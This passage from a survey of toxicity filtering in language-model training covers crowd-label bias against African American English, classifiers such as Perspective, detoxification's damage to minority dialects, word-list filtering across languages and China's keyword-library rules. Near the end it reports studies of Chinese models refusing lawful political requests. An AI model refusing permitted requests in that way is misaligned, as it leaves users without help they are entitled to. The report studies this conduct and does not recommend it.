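|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made workers significantly less likely to think that an AAE tweet could offend someone. Only the information about race significantly changed how offensive the workers themselves found the tweets. Some may have softened their answers so as not to seem prejudiced, and three-quarters of them were white, so the new labels are not necessarily right. But the experiment shows that a label depends on what the labeller knows. A classifier trained on labels from people who saw only the text will reproduce judgements they made without knowing the dialect.

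### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are a harder test. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* uses 109 tweets from people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, with eight slurs swapped into them. Six annotators, all transgender or non-binary, judged 15.5 percent of the resulting posts harmful if the writer belonged to the targeted group, and 82.4 percent if the writer did not.

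The study tested two similar classifiers, Perspective and the open Detoxify, and three language models of the time, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. None had a precision above 0.4 on posts by members of the group. Flagging every post would have given a precision of about 0.155, and several of the models did little better. The test was somewhat harsh on the classifiers, because the team had chosen tweets that Detoxify already scored as highly toxic. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data, so Perspective probably shares many of its mistakes.

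Telling the language models that the author belonged to the group helped only a little. Adding four worked examples with explanations helped GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 more, though their F1 scores reached only 0.47 and 0.53. These models are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of what a model of late 2026 could do.

The study used regression to predict each language model's harm score from the slur alone, which shows how far the model was acting as a word list. The choice of slur explained at least 19 percent of the variation in the models' scores, but no more than 5 percent of the variation in the annotators' judgements. The models depended less on the slur as the prompts gave more context.

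### Where a classifier does better than a list

Even so, the classifiers did better on these posts than a word list would have. In 464 of them, the wording showed that the author belonged to the group, for example through "us". A list containing the eight slurs would have flagged all 464. The published precision and recall imply that only 15 were harmful, that Detoxify flagged roughly half of the 464, and that Perspective flagged about 90. Most of the posts Perspective flagged were harmless, but it still correctly left more than three-quarters of the harmless posts unflagged.

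Classifiers can also catch abuse that contains no obscenities. One template in Dixon and colleagues' test set was "___ people are gross and universally terrible", which an obscenity list would miss. A list of identity terms would match it, but would also match "___ people are just like everyone else". Jigsaw's original model ranked toxic phrases above harmless ones about 95 percent of the time, but the test was easy because words such as "hate" and "gross" identified the toxic phrases.

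In a review of ten years of research on Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which it missed hate speech that relies on background knowledge and flagged people who were arguing against hate. Like an untranslated word list, a learned classifier can also miss abuse in some languages. Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

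### Detoxifying a trained model

Developers used toxicity classifiers to change what language models wrote. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four such methods on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One fine-tuned the model on comments labelled harmless. Two pushed the model away from toxic words as it wrote. The fourth generated ten replies and kept the one that a classifier scored as least toxic. All four depended on the same Jigsaw comments.

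The team measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. A model with a perplexity of 20 does as badly as one that chooses at random among 20 equally likely tokens. The steering method PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. GPT-2 was already about three times worse on African American English than on White-aligned English, and another steering method, GeDi, made it almost 400 times worse at its strongest setting.

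The comparison for African American English used pairs of tweets with the same meaning in the two dialects, so subject matter can't explain the gap. The switch from website comments to Twitter probably caused some of the overall damage.

Xu and colleagues also asked crowd workers to compare the detoxified models' continuations of tweets with those of plain GPT-2. The methods reduced toxicity but made the writing worse, and more so when the opening was in AAE. Every detoxified model tended to change the subject after AAE openings, and in one example GeDi's continuation was gibberish.

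Xu and colleagues blamed the labels. Crowd workers mistake AAE for abuse, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so dialect markers and identity terms become associated with toxicity. A method that steers a model away from toxicity then steers it away from those words too. This is more serious than wrongly deleting a comment, because it affects everything the model writes afterwards.

### Filtering the training data with a classifier

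Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used Perspective to filter C4 and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each version (*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, 2021). C4 had already been filtered with the blocklist, so the experiment shows the effect of applying a classifier after a list. The table's third column gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a toxic prompt scores above 0.5 on Perspective. The last column gives the loss on Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

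| Pages removed | Pages left | Toxic continuation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | 2.87 |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 2.93 |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 2.97 |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 3.14 |

The filters made the models less toxic, and human raters agreed, but they also removed a large amount of harmless text. Only 0.6 percent of the pages in C4 had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. The filter with a threshold of 0.2 removed 15 percent of the corpus, so at most 4 percent of the pages it removed were toxic by that standard. With a threshold of 0.05, under 1 percent of the removed pages were toxic. C4's blocklist, which has a reputation for bluntness, removed under 8 percent of pages.

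The strictest filter made the model about as good at predicting text as an unfiltered one a third of its size. Loss rose by 7 percent on the least toxic pages and by 34 percent on the most toxic, where a larger rise was intended. It also rose more on AAE tweets than on White-aligned ones, and more on text about women actors than about men, although the unfiltered model had predicted text about men and women actors almost equally well. Among the ethnic groups tested, loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

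Welbl and colleagues then compared Perspective's scores for the models' outputs with human ratings. After the strongest interventions, human raters judged most of the texts that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Of the strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay". Perspective also gave continuations of AAE prompts higher toxicity scores than continuations of White-aligned ones, but human raters found no clear difference. When one classifier both filters the training text and grades the model, its mistakes affect both steps, so a developer who kept reducing the score at that point might only have been teaching the model to avoid the word "gay".

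Filtering also weakened the model's ability to recognise toxicity. A classifier built on the strictly filtered model's internal representations had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.78 for one built on the unfiltered model's. In a larger study, Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of C4 and the Pile, another large corpus, using Perspective thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3. Removing toxic text made models write less of it, but made them worse at identifying it and at answering questions in most subjects.

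Longpre and colleagues also tried filters meant to keep well-written text. Unlike the toxicity filters, these improved performance and made the output more toxic, even though they too reduced the amount of training data. Toxic text was not necessarily poorly written, since the books in the Pile were among the best-written texts and also the most toxic. For some purposes, Longpre and colleagues recommended an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic pages. That would suit a developer building a model to moderate comments.

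### Leaving some toxic text in

All of this work treated toxic text as a harm to weigh against other harms. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that some of it may be useful, because a model trained on more of it may be easier to correct later.

Their reasoning concerns how a model stores concepts. Researchers often treat a concept as a direction in the space of a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. Li and colleagues measured the entanglement of concept i by its largest overlap with any other concept:

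E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all j other than i

v_i and v_j are vectors of length 1, so E is 0 when a concept overlaps with no other and 1 when it shares a direction with another. If toxicity is badly entangled, pushing a model away from it also pushes the model away from something harmless. In a tiny model that had to represent 12 concepts in four dimensions, giving neglected concepts more training data made them less entangled.

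In the main experiment, the team trained OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on "clean" text from C4 and toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its hostility. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added 4chan until it made up 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent of the total, training each model twice. They then applied several corrections. Steering shifts the model's activations away from the toxicity direction while it writes, supervised fine-tuning trains it on good replies, and DPO trains it on pairs of better and worse replies. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups.

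| Correction | Clean data | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without correction, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model, but with any of the corrections it was less toxic. Steering worked best when about 10 percent of the training data came from 4chan. With weak steering, the model still predicted text almost as well as the clean model, with a loss of 2.65 against 2.63.

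The strong-steering result is less impressive than it looks because strong steering damaged the 4chan model more. Its loss rose to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the clean model. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean model, since their losses were then nearly equal. In that comparison, the 4chan model was still far less toxic on ToxiGen, scoring 8.2 against the clean model's 19.8. It had no advantage on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings from the web, where it scored 14.3 against 13.3.

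Other reasons for caution are that the models were small and that Perspective graded the output. With strong steering, 38.5 percent of adversarial prompts succeeded against the 4chan model and 46 percent against the clean model, but the test used 200 prompts, so the gap could be due to chance. Developers who release a model's weights can't make users keep the steering on, and without it the 4chan model is worse than the clean one. Li and colleagues say that developers should find the right amount of toxic training data by experiment, and they leave open whether the result holds for other kinds of unwanted text.

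The finding weakens the assumption that using blocklists to remove more abuse always makes the finished model safer. It does not show that developers should restore the text that C4's filter removed. Much of that text was pornography or ordinary medical and legal writing, and none of it was selected to teach a model what abuse looks like.

### After Perspective

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without giving users a way to keep an old version. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to harmless and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49 percent. A model tested after the update could therefore look safer than one tested before it, even if both produced identical text.

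Perspective's closure makes old results impossible to repeat. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets as a fixed record, and have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions it gave raters. Without those, outsiders can measure the bias against African American English but can't tell whether it came from the choice of raters, their instructions or the comments they saw.

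Learned classifiers share some of the faults of word lists. Detoxify was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, and according to its documentation, it may score swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, an audit by Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), annotators would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences that a group of word lists and classifiers flagged.

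Jigsaw published its labelled comments and documented its own model's failures, as Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge, but it never released the exact models that produced the scores. From January 2027, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to rerun Perspective on an old page, whereas anyone can still check that page against the Shutterstock list.

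## Word lists in later pretraining corpora, 2020 to 2026

Developers kept using word lists after C4, but few copied its rule of deleting any page that contained a listed word. Google applied that rule again in 2020, to about a hundred languages. Other teams shortened the list, limited the share of listed words on a page, or checked only the web address.

### The C4 rule in 101 languages

Google trained mT5, a multilingual version of T5, on a corpus called mC4. Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020) set out in *mT5* to change the T5 recipe as little as possible. Because some languages are rare on the web, they used 71 monthly releases of Common Crawl instead of one. Many languages don't use English punctuation, so they replaced the rule that lines must end in it with a requirement that each page have three lines of at least 200 characters. They also lowered the language detector's confidence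 threshold from 99 to 70 percent. They kept the blocklist step, which removed every page containing a "bad word", and cited the Shutterstock list.

That list has only 28 versions, so at least 73 of the 101 languages had no list of their own. The filter either skipped pages in those languages or checked them against a list written for another language, but Xue and colleagues don't say which. They describe the step in a single clause and don't say why they kept it or how many pages it removed.

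A filter that uses a different word list for each language also depends on the language detector. If the detector tags a French page as Italian, the filter will search it for Italian obscenities. *IT5* (2022), which describes a family of Italian models, cites an audit in which 16 percent of a random sample of mC4 had the wrong language tag. The IT5 team cleaned the Italian part of mC4 again before training on it.

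Some users of the Japanese part also wanted further cleaning. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for filtered-mc4* describes a tool that rejects pages matching any pattern the user supplies. Its example searches Japanese pages for terms for casual sex partners, dating sites and the like, and sets a maximum of three matches. Japanese has no spaces between words, so the pattern has to match substrings. The word for "sex", *sekkusu*, is also the end of *yunisekkusu*, "unisex", so the example skips it when *yuni* comes just before it. Without this exception, which a programmer who didn't know Japanese would probably have missed, the filter could reject pages selling unisex clothes.

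### A separate list and cutoff for each language

BigScience, a year-long research collaboration with over a thousand participants, built the ROOTS corpus to train its model BLOOM. It covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Participants chose the sources for 62 percent of the corpus. The other 38 percent came from OSCAR, a corpus of crawled web pages, and BigScience used a word list to clean this part.

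The ROOTS list targeted only pornographic spam, a narrower purpose than C4's. According to *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, contributors gathered existing lists, and native speakers cut them down. The native speakers were supposed to keep only words that are always used in a sexual context, and to remove words with medical, scientific or everyday uses, all insults, and every word referring to race or sexual orientation.

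Shutterstock had listed words it would not want to suggest to someone, whereas BigScience in effect listed only words with no innocent use. By that standard, neither "sex" nor "twink", the entry that Bender and colleagues had objected to, belongs on the list. The resulting lists were short. According to the change log on Hugging Face, the developers renamed their "badwords" to "flagged words" in January 2022 and added a new list of 68, while Shutterstock's English list has about 400 entries. As a result, the filter could no longer catch hate speech, except on pages that were also pornographic.

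The program removes a document if its flagged-word ratio, the share of its words on the list, is above a cutoff. The code on Hugging Face uses a separate program to divide Chinese text into words. In Vietnamese, spaces separate syllables instead of words, so the code also looks up groups of two or three syllables. If a language has no list, all documents in that language pass this filter.

Native speakers chose the cutoffs with a tool that showed how each setting affected sample documents. BigScience used OSCAR only for the 13 languages in which speakers had chosen cutoffs. Together, the filters, including those for repetition and garbled text, removed between 5.2 percent of documents (Basque) and 48.8 percent (Bengali). Even after filtering, the English web pages tended to have a higher flagged-word ratio than the sources that participants had picked by hand.

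### Why a ratio removes less than a single match

C4's blocklist, which removed any page containing a listed word, cut under 8 percent of pages. The ROOTS filter, which removed documents when the ratio of listed words passed a cutoff, cut about 1 percent. The two teams also used different lists on different text, so the choice of rule explains only part of the gap. With the same list and text, a ratio rule can never remove more than a one-match rule, because every document above the cutoff contains at least one listed word.

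The table applies three rules to five invented documents.

| Document | Words | Listed words | One match | More than three matches | Ratio above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry comment | 20 | 1 | Removed | Kept | Removed |
| News report | 600 | 1 | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Article on sex education | 2,000 | 5 | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| Novel | 80,000 | 40 | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| Pornographic spam | 300 | 45 | Removed | Removed | Removed |

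Filtering by count keeps the news report, and filtering by ratio also keeps the article and the novel, whose 40 listed words make up only 0.05 percent of its text. Filtering by ratio still removes the short comment, though BigScience partly avoided this problem because another of its filters had already removed documents with too few words. A ratio also catches spam much better than abuse, because pornographic spam repeats its keywords, while a long article that argues for expelling a minority may use one slur or none.

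### Lists made by people who don't speak the language

A harmless word in one language can look like an offensive word in another. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues describe an English profanity detector that flagged the German word "die", one of the words for "the", as profane in every context. Any German page would have scored badly. Checking English pages against a French list can cause the same problem, since "bite" is a vulgar French word for the penis.

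Translating a word list adds further errors. If a translator turns the English vulgarity "cock" into the French *coq*, a rooster, the French filter will delete pages about poultry and miss the word French speakers use. Translating the list back into English may not reveal the mistake, because *coq* can come back as "cock". In a language with many word endings, a list of dictionary forms only will also miss most uses of a word.

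Lists in different languages also tend to have different origins. For a 2024 contest in rewriting toxic text, organisers published toxic-word lists in nine languages on Hugging Face. They took several from earlier projects, made the Amharic and Arabic lists themselves, and added words from a Facebook collection to all nine. A developer who used one cutoff for every language, such as a ratio of 2 percent, would remove more text in the languages with longer, looser lists. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that fluent speakers chose both the terms and the threshold for each language, which avoids this problem.

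The difficulty is finding enough speakers. BigScience found them for 13 languages. FineWeb2, a web corpus, supports 1,915 languages, but even the merged list with the Klingon entries covers only 75.

*DCAD-2000* (2025), which describes a corpus in over 2,000 languages, argues that fixed thresholds often fail and replaces them with anomaly detection. The program measures eight features of each document, including the flagged-word ratio, according to the dataset's page (OpenBMB, *DCAD-2000*). An algorithm then looks for documents with unusual combinations of features. One algorithm the team tested, Isolation Forest, repeatedly splits the documents at random feature values and treats those isolated after a few splits as anomalies.

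This method removes the need to choose a cutoff for flagged words, but people still have to write the lists. It also detects unusual pages, which are not necessarily bad ones. If pornographic spam makes up a large part of the crawl in a small language, spam pages are not anomalies there, so the method won't flag them and might flag a well-written essay instead.

### Measuring profanity in The Pile

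EleutherAI assembled The Pile from 22 sources without using a profanity filter. Gao and colleagues, who developed it, describe using profanity-check, the detector that flagged "die", only to measure how much profanity each source contained. They thought it better to document troubling content than to eliminate it, because what is suitable for training depends on what the model is for. Stranisci and Hardmeier incorrectly write that the developers used profanity-check to remove toxic text.

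They had first planned to use a word list, and tried to sort a public list of "naughty words" into sexual terms, slurs, both and neither. They gave up because people misspell words on purpose to evade such lists, new words soon make any list out of date, and a word's category can depend on context.

Profanity-check is a classifier trained on data that included several profanity lists. Gao and colleagues ran it on individual words from English text and calculated the percentage it flagged. This amounts to using a lexicon, because the classifier sees each word without context. They also ran it on whole sentences. It flagged a smaller percentage of words in The Pile as a whole than in the part that came from Common Crawl.

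They did filter that part for quality, using a FastText classifier that compared crawled pages with pages Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They set it to keep about 24 percent. Even without a list of banned words, this could have removed a lot of abuse or a lot of harmless informal writing.

They also rejected entire sources, including the US Congressional Record, in which they found a large amount of extremely racist text, and Literotica, an erotic fiction site, partly because of its racial stereotypes. The Congressional Record is a useful test for word lists because a list of obscenities would find little in formal speeches defending segregation, yet people who read the source decided that a general-purpose model should not learn from it. Excluding it also removed two centuries of political debate, which a page-level filter might have kept.

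### Web addresses, counts and published signals

The filter for RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, checked web addresses for listed words instead of checking page text. The 2023 paper's reason was that rules like C4's can easily block medical and legal pages. The filter combined a blocklist of 4.6 million domains with a score for words in the address, weighted by severity. The most severe words counted even inside a longer string, others counted only as whole words, and the mildest, which have many innocent uses, counted only when two appeared together.

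A web address is short and its owner usually chose it to attract visitors, so a sexual term there is much better evidence of a pornographic site than the same term in a 2,000-word page. The rule keeps a hospital's page on sexual health if the page's address contains no listed term. But it cannot catch an abusive post on an ordinary forum, where the address may identify the post only by a number.

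When Meta prepared the data for Llama 3, it counted "dirty words" to find adult websites that domain blocklists miss, as Ball and Hackemann (2026) describe in *Position*. Meta therefore did more than detect toxic text and leave it in, the practice that Stranisci and Hardmeier report. Meta credited the idea of counting words to the C4 team, though C4's filter required only one match. Meta did not publish its word list or the number of matches it required.

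OpenAI also filtered sexual content from GPT-4's pretraining data. The model's system card, a safety report from 2023, describes combining a lexicon with classifiers to find documents likely to contain inappropriate erotic text. The card does not include the lexicon, the threshold or the number of documents removed. It also does not explain whether a document had to fail both checks or only one. If failing one was enough, the filter would have removed the lexicon's false positives as well as the classifiers'. A rule that required failing both would have kept a medical page that matched the lexicon but passed the classifiers.

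Together AI let users decide how to filter RedPajama-V2, its 2023 web corpus. The corpus came with more than 40 measurements of document quality, including the number of matches with the Shutterstock list. A developer can reproduce C4's rule by rejecting every document with a match, or can divide the matches by the document's length and use that ratio. Someone training a moderation model could instead select the documents with the most matches. An auditor can compare these choices without running the matching program again.

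Publishing the counts doesn't improve the list. Users can't tell from a count of three whether the page contained three slurs or the word "sex" three times, so anyone who objects to particular entries has to go back to the text.

### What developers disclose

To find out how common each method was, Stranisci and Hardmeier collected reports on models that ranked well on six public leaderboards, along with papers those reports cited. They searched these documents for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "hate". From 55 papers they identified eight strategies for keeping harmful text out of a model's training data.

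| Strategy | How developers use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Train only on trusted collections | BERT |
| Document seeding | Select pages by a sign of approval, such as Reddit votes | GPT-3 |
| Quality-based | Drop pages unlike a trusted sample | Gopher |
| Toxicity classifier | Drop text that a trained model flags | Dolma |
| Rule-based | Apply word lists or other simple rules | C4 |
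| URL blocklist | Drop pages from listed websites | RefinedWeb |
| Human involvement | Have people choose sources or label text | ROOTS |
| Safety policy | Apply the developer's own policy | Gemini |

The survey's table lists only three model families under rule-based filtering, T5, Falcon and Google's Gemma, which makes word lists look rarer than they were. It puts BLOOM under human involvement, although BLOOM's developers also used flagged-word lists, and Llama 3 under safety policy. GPT-4 is one of ten models for which the survey found no mention of a strategy, although its system card mentions a lexicon. The table classifies models by what their developers emphasised, and many developers combined several methods.

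Stranisci and Hardmeier also describe a rise and fall in openness about filtering. Developers of early models such as BERT mostly ignored harmful text. A second group, influenced by critics such as Bender and colleagues, published their filters and sometimes, as with C4, both the filtered and unfiltered data. Most later developers released neither their filtering code nor the results. Dolma's developers were an exception, and they were also among the few to test their toxicity classifier on different dialects of English.

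By 2024, the date of the newest models in the survey, developers typically described their filtering in a sentence or two. In its Gemma report, Google mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" for removing harmful or low-quality content. The heuristics might include a list of 400 obscenities, a list of 68, or no list. In the Gemini report, Google refers to safety filtering based on its policies but doesn't describe the filter. Reports that mention no filter are even harder to interpret, because the developer may still have used one.

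Keeping a word list secret has some justification, since a published list helps spammers avoid the listed words and a company may regard its data cleaning as a commercial advantage. But secrecy prevents audits like the one Dodge and colleagues carried out on C4. Ball and Hackemann add that keyword rules can remove particular facts or historical events from training data just as they remove pornography. If the list is secret, outsiders have to look for such gaps by questioning the finished model, and they may not know what to ask about.

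## Keyword lists required by Chinese rules, 2023 to 2026

Google, Meta and other Western developers chose for themselves whether to count "dirty words" in their training data. In China, under an official technical document from 2024 and a national standard from 2025, developers of generative AI are to keep a word list, or "keyword library", of at least 10,000 entries. The binding regulation behind these documents does not mention keywords.

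### From regulation to standard

The binding rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued with six other government bodies in July 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt research and products that the public can't use.

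The Measures ban content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. Developers must take training data from "lawful sources" and guard against discrimination when they select it. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Penalties range from a warning to an order to suspend the service, and a company that has committed a crime can be prosecuted.

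The Measures don't specify how to carry out the assessment, so TC260, a national committee on cybersecurity standards, issued instructions in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Companies assess themselves or hire someone to do it, and submit the report when they file. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, other AI companies and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the document.

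In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued a revised version as a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November. The prefix "GB/T" means that the standard is recommended, while mandatory standards use "GB". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published English translations of both documents. It says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard while Chinese companies are competing fiercely and releasing models quickly.

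### What the keyword library has to contain

Both documents list 31 risks, and the keyword library has to cover 17 of them. Eight are listed as violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, harm to the national image, terrorism, false information and pornography. The other nine are kinds of discrimination, such as by ethnicity, sex, age or health. The library should have at least 200 keywords for each of the first eight risks and at least 100 for each of the other nine. The company should update it at least once a week.

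These minimums add up to 2,500 entries. A company can choose the topics of the remaining 7,500, and would meet the numerical requirements whether those entries covered pornography or criticism of the government.

The minimum sizes are also not strictly binding. TC260 wrote that the keyword library "shall" be comprehensive but "should" contain at least 10,000 entries, and explained that failing a "should" provision does not change the overall result of the assessment. The 2025 standard moved the whole passage to an appendix marked "for reference", and none of the standard's pass-or-fail checks involves counting the entries.

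Neither document fixes how many matches should remove a text, or how much text to remove. Chinese developers have used very different rules:

- Huawei's *PanGu-α* (2021) describes a list of 724 sensitive words, with the team removing documents that contained more than three of them.
- *Yuan 1.0* (2021) describes 9,759 words in two classes. A word from the "black" class removed the whole article, and one from the "blue" class only the paragraph.
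- *ChineseWebText 2.0* (2024) describes removing a text if sensitive words made up more than half the characters in any line.

Under the last rule, a 20-character sentence that names a banned event in four characters would stay, because only a fifth of it is sensitive. If the four characters were a "black" word, Yuan's rule would delete the whole article. The length of the library, which the documents specify precisely, is therefore a poor guide to how much text a developer will remove. Yuan's developers already had a list of about that size, with nearly 10,000 entries, two years before the Measures.

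### Cleaning the training data

A developer first samples a data source, such as a website, and must not collect from it if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collecting, the developer samples again and applies the same limit. All the remaining data then goes through a filter. Both documents list keywords, classifiers and manual spot checks as filtering methods, and the 2025 standard allows others. Finally, the developer tests samples of the filtered data. The table gives these limits and those for the finished model, which are the same in both documents.

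| What the developer checks | Sample | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A data source | Size not fixed | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| Filtered data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items | At least 96% pass |
| Filtered data, checked by keywords or classifiers | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% pass |
| The model's replies to test questions | At least 1,000 questions | At least 90% pass |
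| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

A keyword list can pass the manual check while missing most banned pages. If a source has 100,000 pages, the rules allow at most 5,000 of them to be banned. For 96 percent of the remaining pages to be acceptable, the filter can leave about 3,960 banned pages and needs to remove only 1,040. A list with a recall of 21 percent would be enough, assuming it removed no harmless pages.

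The automatic check has a different weakness. If a developer deletes every text that matches the library and then checks a sample with the same library, the sample will score 100 percent no matter how much the library missed. Only the people reading the 4,000 items can find what it missed.

The rules set no limit on how much harmless text a filter may remove. They do limit refusals by finished models, which may refuse at most 5 percent of the questions they ought to answer. These must include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups. A company would fail if its chatbot refused every question on those subjects, but it could delete every page about them from its training data without breaking a numerical rule, as long as the model still gave acceptable answers.

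TC260-003 also banned the use of any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws. This could exclude far more text than a keyword library would, because China blocks entire foreign websites. The 2025 standard does not repeat the clause.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which helped draft TC260-003, published a detailed account of its own filtering in the same month. *WanJuan-CC* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes cleaning English web pages with a blocklist of about 13 million domains and another of 36,289 words. The laboratory tried to leave out words that would delete too much, and used two BERT classifiers, for toxicity and pornography, to catch what the word list missed. It trained the toxicity classifier on labelled comments from a public competition run by Jigsaw, an American company, and so relied on Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. The paper describes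 the 36,289 entries only as "unsafe words", so it is unclear whether any were political.

### Checking prompts and replies

The documents also require companies to check what users type into the service after training, by keywords, classifiers or other means. Under TC260-003, a user who entered banned material three times in a row, or five times in a day, could lose access. The 2025 standard lets each company set its own limits but requires it to announce them.

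The 2025 standard lists keyword libraries as a way to check the replies of models that run on a phone or computer. The device has to update its library when it goes online. A word list suits this job because it needs little computing power.

The weekly updates also make more sense for a live filter than for pretraining, because a developer can add a new euphemism to a filter within minutes but can't retrain a large model every week.

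### What companies do in practice

Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes at length from a July 2024 *Financial Times* article on the reviews. According to people involved, CAC officials tested models from ByteDance, Alibaba and others with batches of questions, many about politics and President Xi Jinping. Companies first removed problematic text from their training data and built a database of sensitive keywords. An employee of one company said the company failed the first time for reasons that "weren't very clear", consulted its peers, and passed after months of "guessing and adjusting".

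The difference between "shall" and "should" may not matter much to companies if they have to guess what the reviewers want. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that the CAC asked for 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse, more than the minimums of 2,000 and 500 that TC260-003 suggests. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

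Researchers outside these companies can test only the finished models. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models. According to CEIAS, the Chinese models refused 30 to 60 percent and the Western ones at most 3 percent. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not simply weaker or more cautious in general.

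In a more controlled test, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They changed only the city names and the word for the government, so that each request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese-developed models refused the China version substantially more often. They were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help state an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors removed calls to collective action more than criticism.

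A word list could have produced part of this result, since the requests differed by only a few words. Liu and colleagues counted a block by the provider's review system as a refusal, so some refusals may have come from separate software rather than the model. Their experiments could not separate the effects of such filters from those of training, or show that regulation caused the difference.

Other evidence points to training as a source of the censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, found few outright refusals but many answers that left out critical material or replaced it with official framing. A filter that matches words can block an answer but can't rewrite it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model carried over to models trained on its output. Those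 models would not inherit a filter on DeepSeek's website.

Even then, a keyword library may not be the cause. Fine-tuning could produce the same answers, and so could training on web text that censors had filtered before developers collected it. Waight (2026) found that Chinese state-coordinated media in training data affects models that the Chinese government does not regulate. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Researchers would have to train the same model with and without the library to isolate its effect, but outsiders have neither the lists nor the training data.

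### The "censor's toolkit" argument

Ball and Hackemann use China as their main example in a 2026 position paper, *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*. They argue that the methods developers use to make models safe, including data filtering, work equally well no matter who chooses the goal. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users.

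They compare three ways to control what a model says. Filtering pretraining data costs the most and requires access to the whole training process, but it has the deepest effect, because a model can't repeat what it never learned unless someone supplies it later. Fine-tuning is cheaper, but users can sometimes get around it. Filters on prompts and replies are the easiest to change and have the shallowest effect. As an example of such a filter, they cite journalists who saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi and then replace it with a refusal.

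Chinese regulators describe their aims differently. The Measures give equal weight to development and security, and call for protecting privacy, minors and people who face discrimination. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that the companies behind Doubao, Qwen and other chatbots tightened their review of training data and output during a CAC campaign against false information, impersonation, vulgar content and harm to minors. Many governments share these aims, and Western developers also filter out pornography and hate. But the same keyword library must also cover "harming the national image", a category broad enough to include accurate reporting. Ball and Hackemann's definition of misuse would cover using the library to remove such reporting, but not using it to remove child abuse material.

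They don't want alignment research to stop, since unsafe models also hurt people. They propose more disclosure, standard tests for censorship, and competition so that users can switch models. They also consider the objection that governments can censor in other ways, such as by banning foreign models. China already does this, but a ban can't control what domestic models write.

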